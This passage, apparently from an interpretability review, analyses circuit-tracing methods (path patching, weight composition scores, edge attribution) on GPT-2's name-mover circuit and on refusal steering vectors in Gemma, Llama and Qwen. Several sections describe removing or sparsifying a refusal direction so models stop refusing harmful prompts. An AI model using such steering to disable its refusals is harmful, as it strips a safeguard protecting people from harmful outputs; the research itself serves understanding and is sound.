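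A test on neurons came closer to checking the ranking itself. Wang ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by how strongly they write to the inputs of the five induction heads. Freezing the top 1,000 removed 19.5% of the induction gain, compared with 0.1% for matched random neurons. Freezing the top 100 removed only 0.6%. So the ranking helped identify a large set of neurons that contributed to induction, but not a small set with a large effect.

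### From pairs of heads to one refusal direction

Wang also used the weights to choose directions. The method pooled the normalised read and write matrices of all heads with the embedding matrices, and took the ten directions with the most combined weight. It then kept the two most closely tied to token position. The Pythia models have no matrix of position embeddings, so for them this last step also needed activations.

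Removing those two directions from the stream eliminated 82–96% of the induction gain in six models, while removing random pairs eliminated at most 3%. But removing the two directions also raised the average loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats, so they matter for much more than induction. Even the smallest rise means that the model typically gave the correct token about a quarter of its former probability. The experiment also doesn't show which components read the directions, a limitation it shares with removing the refusal direction everywhere.

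The exact chance calculation also applies to a refusal direction r. Since r is a single direction, the factor for the writer is at its maximum. For a GPT-2 small head that spreads its weight evenly over 64 directions, the standard deviation rises from 2% to about 17% of the mean. Random orientation is still too easy a baseline to beat, because r may well lie in a part of the stream that many heads read.

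The comparison with other trained pairs is harder to apply to a single direction. GPT-2 small has between 144 and 1,584 head pairs at each layer distance, enough to estimate a typical score and its spread. A single direction has only 12 possible reading heads in each later layer. Pooling the layers would give more scores, but it would mix heads whose typical scores differ. It may be better to score the same head against many other directions from the same layer, such as differences in means between unrelated topics. If r ranked high among them, that would suggest the head reads r more strongly than it reads ordinary content.

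A strong edge from a head that writes r to a later head also doesn't show that the later head reads r. The composition score averages over everything the first head can write, up to 64 independent directions in GPT-2 small, so the later head may be reading one of the others.

Researchers studying induction also knew what the keys had to contain before they looked at the scores, so they could recognise a correct result. No comparable theory of refusal specifies which heads should read r, or whether they should do so through their queries, keys or values.

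## Name mover heads: path patching and weight scores on one known circuit

Researchers also started without such a theory when they studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, because John is giving the drink. *Interpretability in the Wild* found a circuit of 26 attention heads behind this choice by working backwards from the answer, mostly through interventions. Other researchers later compared the weights of the same heads.

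The measure is the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The indirect object had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

### Path patching step by step

Path patching changes what one head sends to one input of a later component, and leaves the sender's other effects alone. Each test needs two prompts. One is an ordinary sentence from the task. The other uses the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lisa gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name repeats, so the sentence no longer determines the answer. To test whether L7H9 affects the query of L9H9:

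1. Run the model on both prompts and store the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give L7H9 its output from the three-name prompt. Hold all other heads at their outputs from the original run. Let the MLPs and the normalisation steps recompute.
3. During that run, record the query that L9H9 would compute at the last token.
4. Run the original prompt once more with a single change, which is to give L9H9 the recorded query. Everything after that recomputes normally.
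5. Compare the logit difference with its value in the original run, and average the change over many prompt pairs (the researchers used more than 200).

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks indirect routes, such as L7H9 changing a head in layer 8 that in turn changes L9H9. The MLPs can still change, so a "direct" effect in this method includes effects that pass through an MLP. A composition score covers only the straight route through the residual stream. Path patching could therefore find a real connection that is not visible in the two heads' weights.

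Testing all 108 heads before layer 9 takes two runs per head and prompt pair, for each receiver.

### From the answer back to the queries

The researchers first used the final residual stream as the receiver, to find the heads that affect the answer directly. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 greatly reduced the logit difference. These three heads, which the researchers called name movers, attend from the last token to the indirect object, with an average attention weight of 0.59, and copy that name. When the researchers multiplied the residual stream at a name by one of these heads' OV matrices, that name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching L10H7 or L11H10 raised the logit difference, because these "negative name movers" lower the score of the name they attend to.

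If a head copies any name it attends to, something must still direct its attention to "Mary". The researchers looked for this signal in the queries. They set aside the values because the name movers simply copy, and the keys because "Mary" comes before "John" is repeated. Each position in GPT-2 can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the key at "Mary" can't reflect the repetition of "John".

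Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads: L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10. Patching any one of them along this path significantly lowered the logit difference. When the researchers patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They named these heads "S-inhibition heads" because they normally reduce attention to the subject. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports the same arrangement in GPT-2 medium, where path patching into the queries of similar copying heads identified L12H3, L13H4 and L13H14.

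Two further experiments show how much the four S-inhibition heads matter, although neither is limited to the query route. With every head outside the circuit fixed at an average output, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Also removing the four S-inhibition heads reduced the difference to 0.24. Keeping just one of the four gave a difference between 0.43 (L7H3) and 1.01 (L8H10).

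In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. When the altered sentence reversed the two people's roles, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Other alterations separated two kinds of information in these outputs: which name to avoid, and where in the sentence that name first appeared. Reversing only the position signal gave −0.99, while reversing only the name signal gave 1.77. A simple sum fits all six combinations fairly well:

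logit difference ≈ 2.31 p + 0.99 t

Here p is 1 for the correct position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and t is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the reversed name. The S-inhibition heads mostly send a position, which could take very few dimensions to encode.

They get that position through their values, from induction heads and from duplicate-token heads such as L3H0, which attend from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence. The induction heads in turn depend on L4H11 through their keys. So this circuit has a known connection through each of a head's three inputs.

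### Splitting a head into single directions

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tried to recover these connections from the weights. They began with ordinary composition scores between whole heads, but pairs that path patching had linked didn't reliably score higher than random pairs.

Their solution was to split each head's matrix with a singular value decomposition. For a head that writes through W = W_O W_V, this gives

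W = Σ_i s_i u_i v_iᵀ

In GPT-2 small the sum has 64 terms. Each term measures how much of the direction v_i its input contains and writes that amount, multiplied by the singular value s_i, along u_i. The v's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's.

If R is the matrix through which a later head reads, the composition score for a single component is

C_i = ‖R u_i‖ / ‖R‖

The singular value cancels, and what remains is the score for a single direction from the worked example, with u_i in place of r. The whole-head score is then an average over the components:

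C² = Σ_i q_i C_i², where q_i = s_i² / Σ_k s_k²

This formula shows how a whole-head score can hide a very strong connection through one direction. If all 64 singular values are equal, and one component scores 0.30 while the others each score 0.04, the whole head scores about 0.055. That is only slightly more than the 0.04 it would score if every component scored 0.04.

In the real model, component 2 of L8H6 (numbered from zero in order of singular value) scored five standard deviations above that head's average component as an input to L9H9's queries. Each of the other S-inhibition heads also had one or two dominant components. Two components of the duplicate-token head L3H0 stood out as inputs to the S-inhibition heads' values.

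The researchers then deleted single components from the weights and measured L9H9's attention to the indirect object minus its attention to the first mention of the subject. Removing the highest-scoring component of one S-inhibition head usually lowered this difference by 7–14%, but removing L7H3's had little effect.

A comparison within the same heads is more convincing. The attention difference averaged about 0.7 in the unaltered model. Keeping only the component of each S-inhibition head that composed most strongly with L9H9 left a difference of 0.3, while keeping only the component with the largest singular value left 0.04. So what a head writes most strongly can be nearly irrelevant to a particular later head, and the weight score identified the component that mattered.

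They could also control L9H9 by replacing a head's output with a multiple of one component's direction. With L8H10, changing the multiple moved L9H9's attention from one name's position to the other's, whichever name was there. Random heads and other components didn't have this effect. Swapping the signals in these directions between matched sentences removed 97.5% of the logit difference, but changed the model's answer to the other name in only 35% of cases. This is good evidence that the directions carry much of the signal, though probably not all of it.

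*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco, 2024) also found that signals between heads in this task often occupy only a few singular vectors.

The method needed a starting point, so Merullo and colleagues took component 6 of L7H9, which they knew composed strongly with L9H9, and scored it against every other head. Many heads from the known circuit stood out, some as writers into the component and some as readers of it. But the researchers judged this by eye, and they had chosen L7H9 because path patching had already found it. The result is evidence that weight scores can extend a partly known circuit, but much weaker evidence that they can find one without a known starting point.

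Splitting heads into components also failed on the key side. No component of L4H11 stood out as an input to the keys of the induction head L5H5, even though whole-head scores had ranked L4H11 first among the possible writers into those keys. A likely reason is that the position signal ("first name or second name") needs only one direction, while a previous-token head has to pass on which of some 50,000 tokens came before, which probably takes many directions. A single refusal direction is more like the position signal, so this failure may matter less for refusal.

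### The highest-scoring head had almost no effect

Merullo and colleagues also used the scores to look for unknown inputs to L9H9's queries. L8H3 had the strongest component of any earlier head, including the four S-inhibition heads. Path patching had not linked L8H3 to the name movers.

Deleting that component changed L9H9's attention difference on the name sentences by less than 0.01, so the head with the highest weight score is one that L9H9 hardly uses on this task. The connection could still matter on other text. L8H3 seems to attend to words that would suit what comes next. For instance, it attends to an earlier "pork" much more after "I am eating" than after "I am drinking". Across 84 such pairs, its attention averaged about 35% for suitable nouns and 5% for unsuitable ones.

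The researchers therefore tested the connection on web text where L8H3 was active. They added −1,000 times the component's output direction to the residual stream and measured L9H9's attention to the word that L8H3 attended to. This attention rose from 9% to 12% on average, but the effect was inconsistent across examples. The choice of measure may be partly responsible, because L8H3 attends to the last token of a phrase and a head that copies the phrase would need to start with the first. Even so, three percentage points is a small change for such a large multiple.

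The score may be high but the effect small because the keys in these texts don't match L8H3's direction, which we can't check from the weights alone.

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) compares patching with a similar key-side score, which measures how well earlier heads' outputs align with a single key direction. Layers with larger patching effects also tended to have higher scores. This agreement is at the level of broad groups of layers, and L8H3 shows why it may not hold for individual heads.

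### Removing a signal and restoring it

Patching has its own weakness because its results depend on the state of the rest of the model. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of measuring one head's effect. Both use a clean prompt, such as the sentence about Mary and John, and a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names.

Noising runs the clean prompt and gives the head its output from the corrupted prompt. The resulting drop in the logit difference is the natural indirect effect, or NIE. Denoising runs the corrupted prompt and gives the head its output from the clean one. The resulting rise is the pure indirect effect, or PIE. The two are related by

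NIE = PIE + INT

where INT, the interaction, measures how far the head's effect depends on whether everything else is in its clean or its corrupted state.

Suppose an attention score is the product of a query signal and a key signal. In the clean run the query signal is 2 and the key signal is 3, and in the corrupted run both are 0. Noising the query signal lowers the score from 6 to 0, so the NIE is 6. Denoising it leaves the score at 2 × 0 = 0, so the PIE is 0 and the interaction is 6.

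Redundancy has the opposite effect. Suppose two heads each supply 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the output is the larger of the two. Noising one head leaves the output at 2 because the other head still supplies 2, but denoising one head raises the output from 0 to 2, so the interaction is −2.

More generally, the interaction is the change in the head's output, multiplied by the change in everything that bypasses the head and by the average curvature of the function that turns the residual stream into the answer:

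INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M and δ_B are the two changes, and H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives. If the rest of the model were linear between the two prompts, the interaction would be zero and both methods would give the same result.

Path patching and weight scores disagree strongly in GPT-2 small. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads on 1,000 prompt pairs. The heads are ranked from most helpful to most harmful.

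| Head | Role | PIE | PIE rank | NIE | NIE rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.58 | 1 | 0.29 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.09 | 2 | −0.47 | 142 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 133 | 1.21 | 1 |
| L7H9 | S-inhibition | 0.20 | 8 | 0.99 | 3 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.00 | 62 | 0.45 | 7 |
| L10H6 | Backup name mover | 0.31 | 5 | 0.18 | 15 |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | 0.08 | 12 | −0.02 | 128 |

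L8H6 ranks first under noising but 133rd under denoising. The corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so restoring L8H6's signal can't make a name mover copy the right name. Restoring L9H9's output does raise the logit difference, even in a sentence about other people, because that output already contains "Mary".

Noising also gives misleading scores for some heads. Replacing the output of L9H6, a name mover, improves the answer, presumably because later heads respond to the change. Noising underrates the backup name movers too, a set of eight heads that were found only after all three name movers were removed. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, and these four rank between 4th and 12th under denoising but between 15th and 128th under noising.

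Three of those four heads (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0) have almost the same effect whether or not the name movers are working, so they don't take over when the name movers fail. L10H2, which isn't one of the four, does take over. Its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 after the name movers are removed. A single head's interaction term combines its dependence on every other component, so researchers have to patch heads in pairs or groups to find which component is responsible.

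Pairwise tests also found more heads that depend on L8H6. Without L8H6, the harmful effect of the negative name mover L11H10 falls by half, from −0.83 to −0.41. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which splits weight matrices into components chosen with the help of activations, traces a route from L8H6's output to L11H10's queries. Removing the components on this route changed where L11H10 attended.

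The rankings also depend on the corrupted prompt. The correlation between the NIE and PIE rankings was 0.51 when the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names and 0.92 when it only swapped the two names. But with swapped names, none of the induction heads ranked in the top 26 under noising, although one of them, L5H5, ranked second with the three-name prompts.

The original path patching experiments inserted corrupted signals into clean runs, which is a form of noising. That helps explain why they found the S-inhibition heads so clearly. Refusal experiments remove the refusal direction from harmful prompts, which resembles noising, and add it to harmless prompts, which resembles denoising. These two interventions could identify different heads and MLPs as readers of the direction in the same model, especially if some heads use it only in combination with other features of a harmful request.

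### Using the keys from a real run

To supply the keys that a query score lacks, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, used a single run of the model. They split the match between a query and an actual key into one contribution from each earlier component:

contribution of component c = (W_Q c) · (W_K n_j)

Here c is the component's output at the query position, scaled by the normalisation step, and n_j is the normalised input at the key position. The method traces such contributions backwards through queries, keys and values. It uses activations but doesn't patch them, so it falls between a pure weight score and an intervention.

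The researchers used 100 name sentences to rank the heads that feed each name mover. On the query side, the highest-ranked S-inhibition head had a median rank of 1 and was among the contributors in every case. On the key side, it had a median rank of 10 and was among the contributors in 48% of cases. This matches the original account, in which the S-inhibition heads act on the queries.

The three methods compare as follows on the circuit's main connections.

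| Connection | Input | Found by path patching | Outlier component in the weights | Median rank by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to name movers | Query | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads | Value | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Previous-token heads to induction heads | Key | Yes | No | 3 |

The ranks in the last column exclude layer-0 heads. Including them changes the S-inhibition heads' median rank on the query side from 1 to 3, because layer-0 heads make large contributions on every prompt. Chen and colleagues distinguished the S-inhibition heads from the layer-0 heads by repeating the analysis on sentences without a repeated name. Across all three inputs, L8H6's share of the credit reaching the name movers fell from 1.5% to 0.6%, while the share of the layer-0 head L0H8 stayed at about 13%. A large contribution is therefore weak evidence of a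 role in the task unless it shrinks when the task is absent. Because the method never changes an activation, it can't show whether the model would have given the same answer without the contribution.

### Readers that a search of value weights would miss

The value-side score ‖W_O W_V r‖ is the simplest to compute for a refusal direction and may be the right score for many heads, but it would have been the wrong one for the name movers. The signal from the S-inhibition heads that matters to them is at the last token, and they attend mainly to the names earlier in the sentence. So they copy little of the signal, however large their value-side scores for it might be. The signal affects their output by changing which name they copy.

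The same could easily be true of refusal. Arditi and colleagues measured the refusal direction at the template tokens just before the answer, where a head also forms the query that determines what information it fetches. A head could read the direction there, attend more to the harmful part of the request, and copy something that doesn't resemble the direction. A search for readers should therefore include query scores. Ahmad and colleagues provide some direct support for these scores. They found that alignment with query weights, but not with key or value weights, tracked how strongly later heads responded to changes in two name movers.

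Heads with high query scores still need a causal test. Without one, the list will include many heads like L8H3. The most specific test subtracts the direction from a head's query input alone, on prompts where the direction is normally present. This test records the head's attention pattern as well as the model's answer, because later heads may offset the change.

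## Refusal steering: tracing readers with edge attribution

Subtracting a direction from one input at a time is slow in a large model. If we add a refusal vector to the residual stream at layer 12 of Llama 3.2 3B, 657 later inputs can read it directly, counting the queries, keys and values of every head, the MLPs and the output layer. Including the connections between later components, there are 124,441 edges, and exact patching needs a separate run for each edge on each text. Cheng and colleagues instead used gradients to estimate the effects of all the edges at once, in three chat models steered towards or away from refusal.

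### From one gradient to every edge

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced this method as edge attribution patching. An edge runs from the output of a component u to one input of a later component v. If u is the sender's output in the ordinary run and u′ is its output in the altered run, then

effect of patching the edge ≈ (u′ − u) · ∂m/∂v

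Here m is a measure of the answer, such as a logit difference, and ∂m/∂v is the gradient of m with respect to v's input. The score is high when the sender's output changes a lot in a direction that m is sensitive to at v's input. One backward pass gives the gradient at every input, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge.

The formula is the first-order term of a Taylor series, so it is exact only where m changes linearly, and attention often changes nonlinearly. Suppose a head attends to two tokens and its attention score for the first is 6 higher than for the second, which gives the first a weight of 0.998. A patch lowers the gap by 8, to −2, and the weight falls to 0.12. The softmax is almost flat at the starting point, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.02, while the actual fall is 0.88.

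Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduced this problem with integrated gradients. Their version, EAP-IG, replaces the single gradient with an average over T points between the two runs:

score(u, v) = (u′ − u) · (1/T) Σ_k ∂m/∂v at point k

With ten evenly spaced points, the estimate in the attention example is 0.88, which is correct to two decimal places.

In a real network, each intermediate run moves the whole input partway, so other components change too. The score therefore doesn't estimate the effect of patching one edge while everything else stays fixed. In the earlier example with a query signal of 2 and a key signal of 3, noising the query signal had an effect of 6 and denoising it had an effect of 0. EAP-IG multiplies the change of 2 by 1.5, the average key signal as it goes from 0 to 3, and gives 3. This splits the interaction equally between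 query and key, which is a reasonable compromise but doesn't match the effect of either intervention.

### The same text with and without the vector

Circuit studies usually compare two different prompts. Cheng and colleagues compared two runs on the same text, one ordinary and one with the steering vector s added at every token. The intermediate points are then simply runs with weaker steering:

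score(u, v) = (u_steered − u_base) · (1/10) Σ_i ∂m/∂v at strength (i − 0.5)/10

The sum runs from i = 1 to 10, so the strengths are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95.

An answer contains many tokens, and after the first difference the steered and unsteered models would write different texts. The researchers therefore used teacher forcing, which means feeding both runs the same fixed answer one token at a time. At each position they found the steered model's most likely next token, y, and the unsteered model's, y*. The measure is

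m = logit(y) − logit(y*)

They skipped positions where the two tokens were the same and averaged the scores over the rest.

They used only prompts on which steering changed a refusal into an answer or vice versa. For Gemma 2 2B, this left 80 harmful and 99 harmless prompts. Either the steered or the unsteered response could serve as the fixed text for each of the two prompt sets, which gave four datasets per model.

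The datasets are uneven because refusals are short. In Llama 3.2 3B, the main steering vector had 14,351 usable positions in compliant answers and 1,643 in refusals. If every position counts equally, about 90% of the evidence comes from compliant text, and a component that matters only for starting a refusal could get a low average score. The imbalance is less worrying because the researchers also built circuits from each dataset alone, in Gemma and Llama, and most of these worked about as well.

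### About a tenth of the edges

To turn scores into a circuit, the researchers took the highest-scoring edges and dropped any that didn't lie on a complete route from the steering layer to the output. They then steered the model while holding every edge outside the circuit at its unsteered value. Faithfulness is the share of the steering effect that remains:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_unsteered) / (m_steered − m_unsteered)

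If steering moves the logit difference from −4 to 6, a circuit that moves it to 4.5 has a faithfulness of 0.85, the threshold used in the study.

| Model | Steering layer | Edges from that layer on | Edges for 85% faithfulness | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 15 | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 20 | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

Random circuits of twice the size, tested in Gemma and Llama, had a faithfulness below 10%. This control is easy to beat, because if a circuit keeps a random fifth of the edges, a route made of three edges survives less than 1% of the time. A better test keeps all the edges outside the circuit and holds the circuit itself at its unsteered values. Faithfulness was then close to zero at every circuit size, so the remaining edges can't produce the effect by themselves.

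The steering effect is therefore concentrated, but not in a short list of readers. For simple one-word tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges. Refusal steering may need more because it changes thousands of different next-token predictions.

### Where the strongest edges lead

The receiving end of each edge shows which kind of input the edge enters. For each model, the table gives each kind's percentage share of all available edges, of the edges in the 85%-faithful circuit, and of the circuit's top edges (100 in Gemma, 1,000 in Llama and 1,500 in Qwen).

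| Input | Gemma 2 2B: available / circuit / top | Llama 3.2 3B: available / circuit / top | Qwen 3 8B: available / circuit / top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 46.1 / 9.1 / 0 | 58.2 / 35.1 / 5.7 | 65.0 / 37.0 / 4.9 |
| Keys | 23.0 / 0.6 / 0 | 19.4 / 8.7 / 1.8 | 16.2 / 6.5 / 0.9 |
| Values | 23.0 / 36.6 / 16 | 19.4 / 34.1 / 31.9 | 16.2 / 29.2 / 24.0 |
| MLPs | 6.8 / 43.6 / 50 | 2.7 / 19.7 / 52.8 | 2.3 / 24.2 / 56.0 |
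| Output layer | 1.1 / 10.2 / 34 | 0.3 / 2.4 / 7.8 | 0.3 / 3.1 / 14.2 |

Each model has the same number of edges into keys as into values, so their counts can be compared directly. Values received about 18 times as many top edges as keys in Llama and 27 times as many in Qwen. In Gemma, values received 16 and keys received none. Several query heads share each key and value head, so these models have two to four times as many edges into queries as into values, yet queries received far fewer of the top edges than values did.

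The whole circuits look less one-sided. More than a third of the edges in the Llama and Qwen circuits enter queries, although this is partly because there are so many query edges. The Llama circuit includes about 6.5% of the available query edges and 19% of the available value edges. So queries receive part of the steering signal in these two models, mostly through many individually weak edges.

The low share for keys partly follows from adding the vector at every token. Ignoring constants, adding s to the key input at token j changes the attention score from token i by

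(W_Q n_i) · (W_K s)

This quantity is the same for every j, apart from differences in normalisation and distance, so the softmax cancels it. A head can therefore have a high key-side weight score for s and still show almost no direct effect. On an ordinary prompt, the refusal direction may be much stronger at some tokens than at others, so the keys could matter more there. The cancellation doesn't apply to queries, because adding s to a query changes the score for token j by (W_Q s) · (W_K n_j), which differs between tokens. The low query share is therefore more informative than the key share.

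Gradient estimates can also miss attention effects. *AtP* (2024) traces many false negatives to saturated attention, as in the example with a weight of 0.998, and finds them especially in queries and keys. Integrated gradients should recover some of these effects, but not if attention stays saturated across the whole range of steering strengths. Holding all attention weights at their unsteered values reduced the steering effect only slightly, which is independent evidence for the low scores.

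The MLP shares are hard to compare with the heads' shares because an edge into an MLP feeds thousands of neurons, while each head has its own edges. A large MLP share could come from a few neurons reading the signal or from most of them. Edges into the output layer are the last step of a route, where a component changes the logits directly, so they don't identify readers.

### Most top edges don't carry the vector itself

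An edge score depends on everything that changed the sender and everything after the receiver. Weight scores for s cover only direct effects, so they are evidence only about edges that start at the steering layer.

Such direct edges make up 2% of the available edges in Gemma but 24% of the top 100. In Llama, they make up about 0.5% of the available edges but 9.9% of the top ones, and in Qwen about 0.4% and 7.7%. Direct reading of the vector is clearly important, but between 76% and 92% of the top edges start at another head or MLP, and comparing the receiver's weights with s can't predict those. A fairer test of weight scores would use only the direct edges (188 in Gemma, 657 in Llama and 785 in Qwen).

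Even a direct edge's score combines how strongly the receiver responds with how much its output affects the answer, because the gradient includes both. A receiver that responds weakly but has a large effect on the answer can therefore score the same as one that responds strongly but has little effect.

### Different vectors, interchangeable circuits

Cheng and colleagues compared three steering vectors in Gemma and Llama. The first was the usual difference in means. They trained the second to make the desired answers more likely, and the third to make desired answers more likely than undesired ones. The cosine similarities between the vectors were 0.10 to 0.42, so projecting one onto another keeps 1% to 18% of its squared length.

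The circuits were much more alike than the vectors. A larger circuit for one vector typically contained at least 90% of the edges in a smaller circuit for another.

Component overlap alone can be a misleading measure of how similar two circuits are. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming a capital's country with one for naming a word's category. Of the components in either circuit, 58% were in both. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran each steering vector through the circuits found for the other two, and every combination kept most of the faithfulness.

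Such different vectors may use the same edges because the early readers respond to a small part that the vectors share, or because these readers read several directions and respond to each vector through a different one. Either way, the rest of the route could be much the same after the early readers respond, and most top edges belong to that later part. The overlap is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about which components read the vectors directly. The vectors also aren't fully independent, because the researchers used the difference-in-means vector to generate some of the training answers for the other two and applied all three at the same layer.

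It is also unclear how much of the shared circuit is specific to refusal. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used EAP-IG to find the important heads and MLPs for six unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions. The tasks shared many MLPs. Deleting another task's circuit reduced a task's accuracy almost as much as deleting its own, differing by 0.7 percentage points on average. These results are for whole components, and edges tend to differ more between tasks. A useful control would be to steer an unrelated behaviour at the same layer and test whether refusal steering can also work through that behaviour's circuit.

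### Only some entries of the vector matter much

The same gradients can also score individual entries of the steering vector. At the steering layer, the score of entry i is

s_i × g_i

where g_i is the average gradient for that entry. The researchers set entries with small gradients to zero and steered with what remained. Most of the effect survived until they had removed about 85% of the entries in Gemma, 96% in Llama and 88% in Qwen. For the three vectors in Gemma and Llama, the entries that remained overlapped more than chance would predict. This supports the idea that the readers respond to a part that the vectors share.

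A weight score for the full vector could therefore give a misleading ranking. A head might have a large output for s because it reads entries that contribute little to refusal. One could compute each weight score for both the full and sparse vectors, and be suspicious of heads that score highly only on the full vector.

The model's components may still read the removed entries, though. Steering also worked after about 40% of the entries were removed at random. The researchers suggest that the refusal signal is spread redundantly over many entries. The full vector may also be stronger than steering requires, since removing a random 40% of the entries lowers its expected dot product with any reader by 40%.

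In the most extreme Llama case, the difference-in-means vector kept only 9 of its 3,072 entries. It still suppressed refusals on one set of harmful prompts almost as well as the full vector (83% compared with 87%), but it induced refusals of harmless requests only 4.5% of the time, compared with 97% for the full vector. A single score combining the two effects would hide this difference. Suppressing refusal may need a weaker intervention than inducing it, or it may depend on different readers. Gemma doesn't show the same pattern, so it may be specific to some models.

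Sparse steering vectors affect more than refusal. On a general text collection, Gemma's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 12.8 without steering, 17.6 with the full vector and 20.1 with 84% of its entries removed. The entries that matter for refusal also affect components that process ordinary text.

### How accurate are the scores?

The original one-gradient method can be quite inaccurate. Syed and colleagues compared its scores with exact patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The scores explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and tended to be about twice as large. EAP-IG did better in Hanna and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small, where its correlation with exact patching was above 0.8 on every task. It mainly improved the ranking of the few dozen most important edges, and its total error wasn't consistently lower than the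 one-gradient method's.

Errors also depend on the task. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the average error on the five most important components, relative to the range of the exact effects. In Gemma 2 2B, the one-gradient error was 17% on sentences like the one about Mary and John, and 52% on factual questions. Integrated gradients still left errors of 7% and 41%, even though they integrated separately for each head, which should be more accurate than moving everything at once. Most of the error came from nonlinear responses in later parts of the network, so examining the patched component alone doesn't reveal it. In GPT-2 small, the previous-token head L4H11 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the one-gradient estimate.

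*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks circuit-finding methods. One of its measures is the gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, averaged across many circuit sizes, so 0 is best. The version of EAP-IG that interpolates between inputs performed best on average. In Gemma 2 2B, its gaps were 0.04 to 0.06, compared with almost 0.7 for random circuits. In Llama 3.1 8B, its gaps ranged from 0.00 on arithmetic to 0.22 on hard science questions.

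Exact patching of single edges wasn't always better. On the name sentences in Qwen 2.5 0.5B, its gap was 0.49, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG. The researchers used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow. Testing edges one at a time also reveals little about the effect of changing thousands of them together.

A method can get a high faithfulness score without finding the right edges. The benchmark includes a model trained to contain a known circuit. In that model, EAP-IG scored an edge from the true circuit higher than an edge outside it only 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is probably the most relevant result in the benchmark for someone looking for particular readers.

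Later entries improved on some of these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that discards edges whose scores change sign between samples of the data. It matched or slightly beat EAP-IG on the name sentences but did worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, with a gap of 0.45 compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. Combining several scoring methods halved the gap on multiple-choice questions in Qwen 2.5 0.5B, from 0.08 to 0.04. Sign changes matter for refusal too, because a head that promotes refusal on some prompts and suppresses it on others could have an average score near zero and be missed.

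Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that errors in one-gradient estimates often recur for the same component across prompts. Corrections learned from a small set of prompts cut the error in average effects by 75–79% on factual questions. A similar approach might work for steering, though nobody has tested it on a steered model. One could patch the direct edges exactly on a few prompts and use the errors to correct the remaining estimates.

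Results also vary with the choice of inputs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Patching* that the circuit found by ordinary patching depends on how researchers design their prompt pairs, and they instead rank components by gradients shared across paraphrases. Steering doesn't require matching two prompts, because both runs use the same text, but its results still depend on the prompts used to compute the vector, the steering strength and the answers used for teacher forcing.

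The results also depend on which layer is steered. Cheng and colleagues studied one layer per model, the one where the difference-in-means vector worked best. Components in earlier layers receive the same input with and without steering, so they can't appear in the circuit. For example, this experiment would miss a head in layer 11 of Llama 3.2 3B even if that head reads a refusal signal on ordinary harmful prompts.

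## Refusal steering: separating the value, attention and MLP routes

A refusal vector can act through the values that attention heads copy, through where the heads attend, and through the MLPs. Cheng and colleagues calculated from the weights what the value route should add. They then blocked one route at a time and measured how much of the steering effect remained.

### What a head copies from the steering vector

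Suppose we add a steering vector s to every token, and let x_j be the rest of the stream at token j. If we write vectors as rows, a later head's output at token i is

h_i = Σ_j A_ij ρ_j ((x_j + s) ⊙ γ) W_OV, where ρ_j = 1 / RMS(x_j + s)

A_ij is the attention weight, γ is the normalisation gain and W_OV combines the head's value and output matrices. Since s is the same at every token, its part comes out of the sum:

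h_i = Σ_j A_ij ρ_j (x_j ⊙ γ) W_OV + (Σ_j A_ij ρ_j) (s ⊙ γ) W_OV

The vector (s ⊙ γ)W_OV is the steering value vector, and we can compute it without running the model. The factor in front of it, Σ_j A_ij ρ_j, depends on the input. Attention weights sum to one, so this factor is a weighted average of the ρ_j and is always positive. The prompt can therefore change how much of the steering value vector a head writes, but not its direction.

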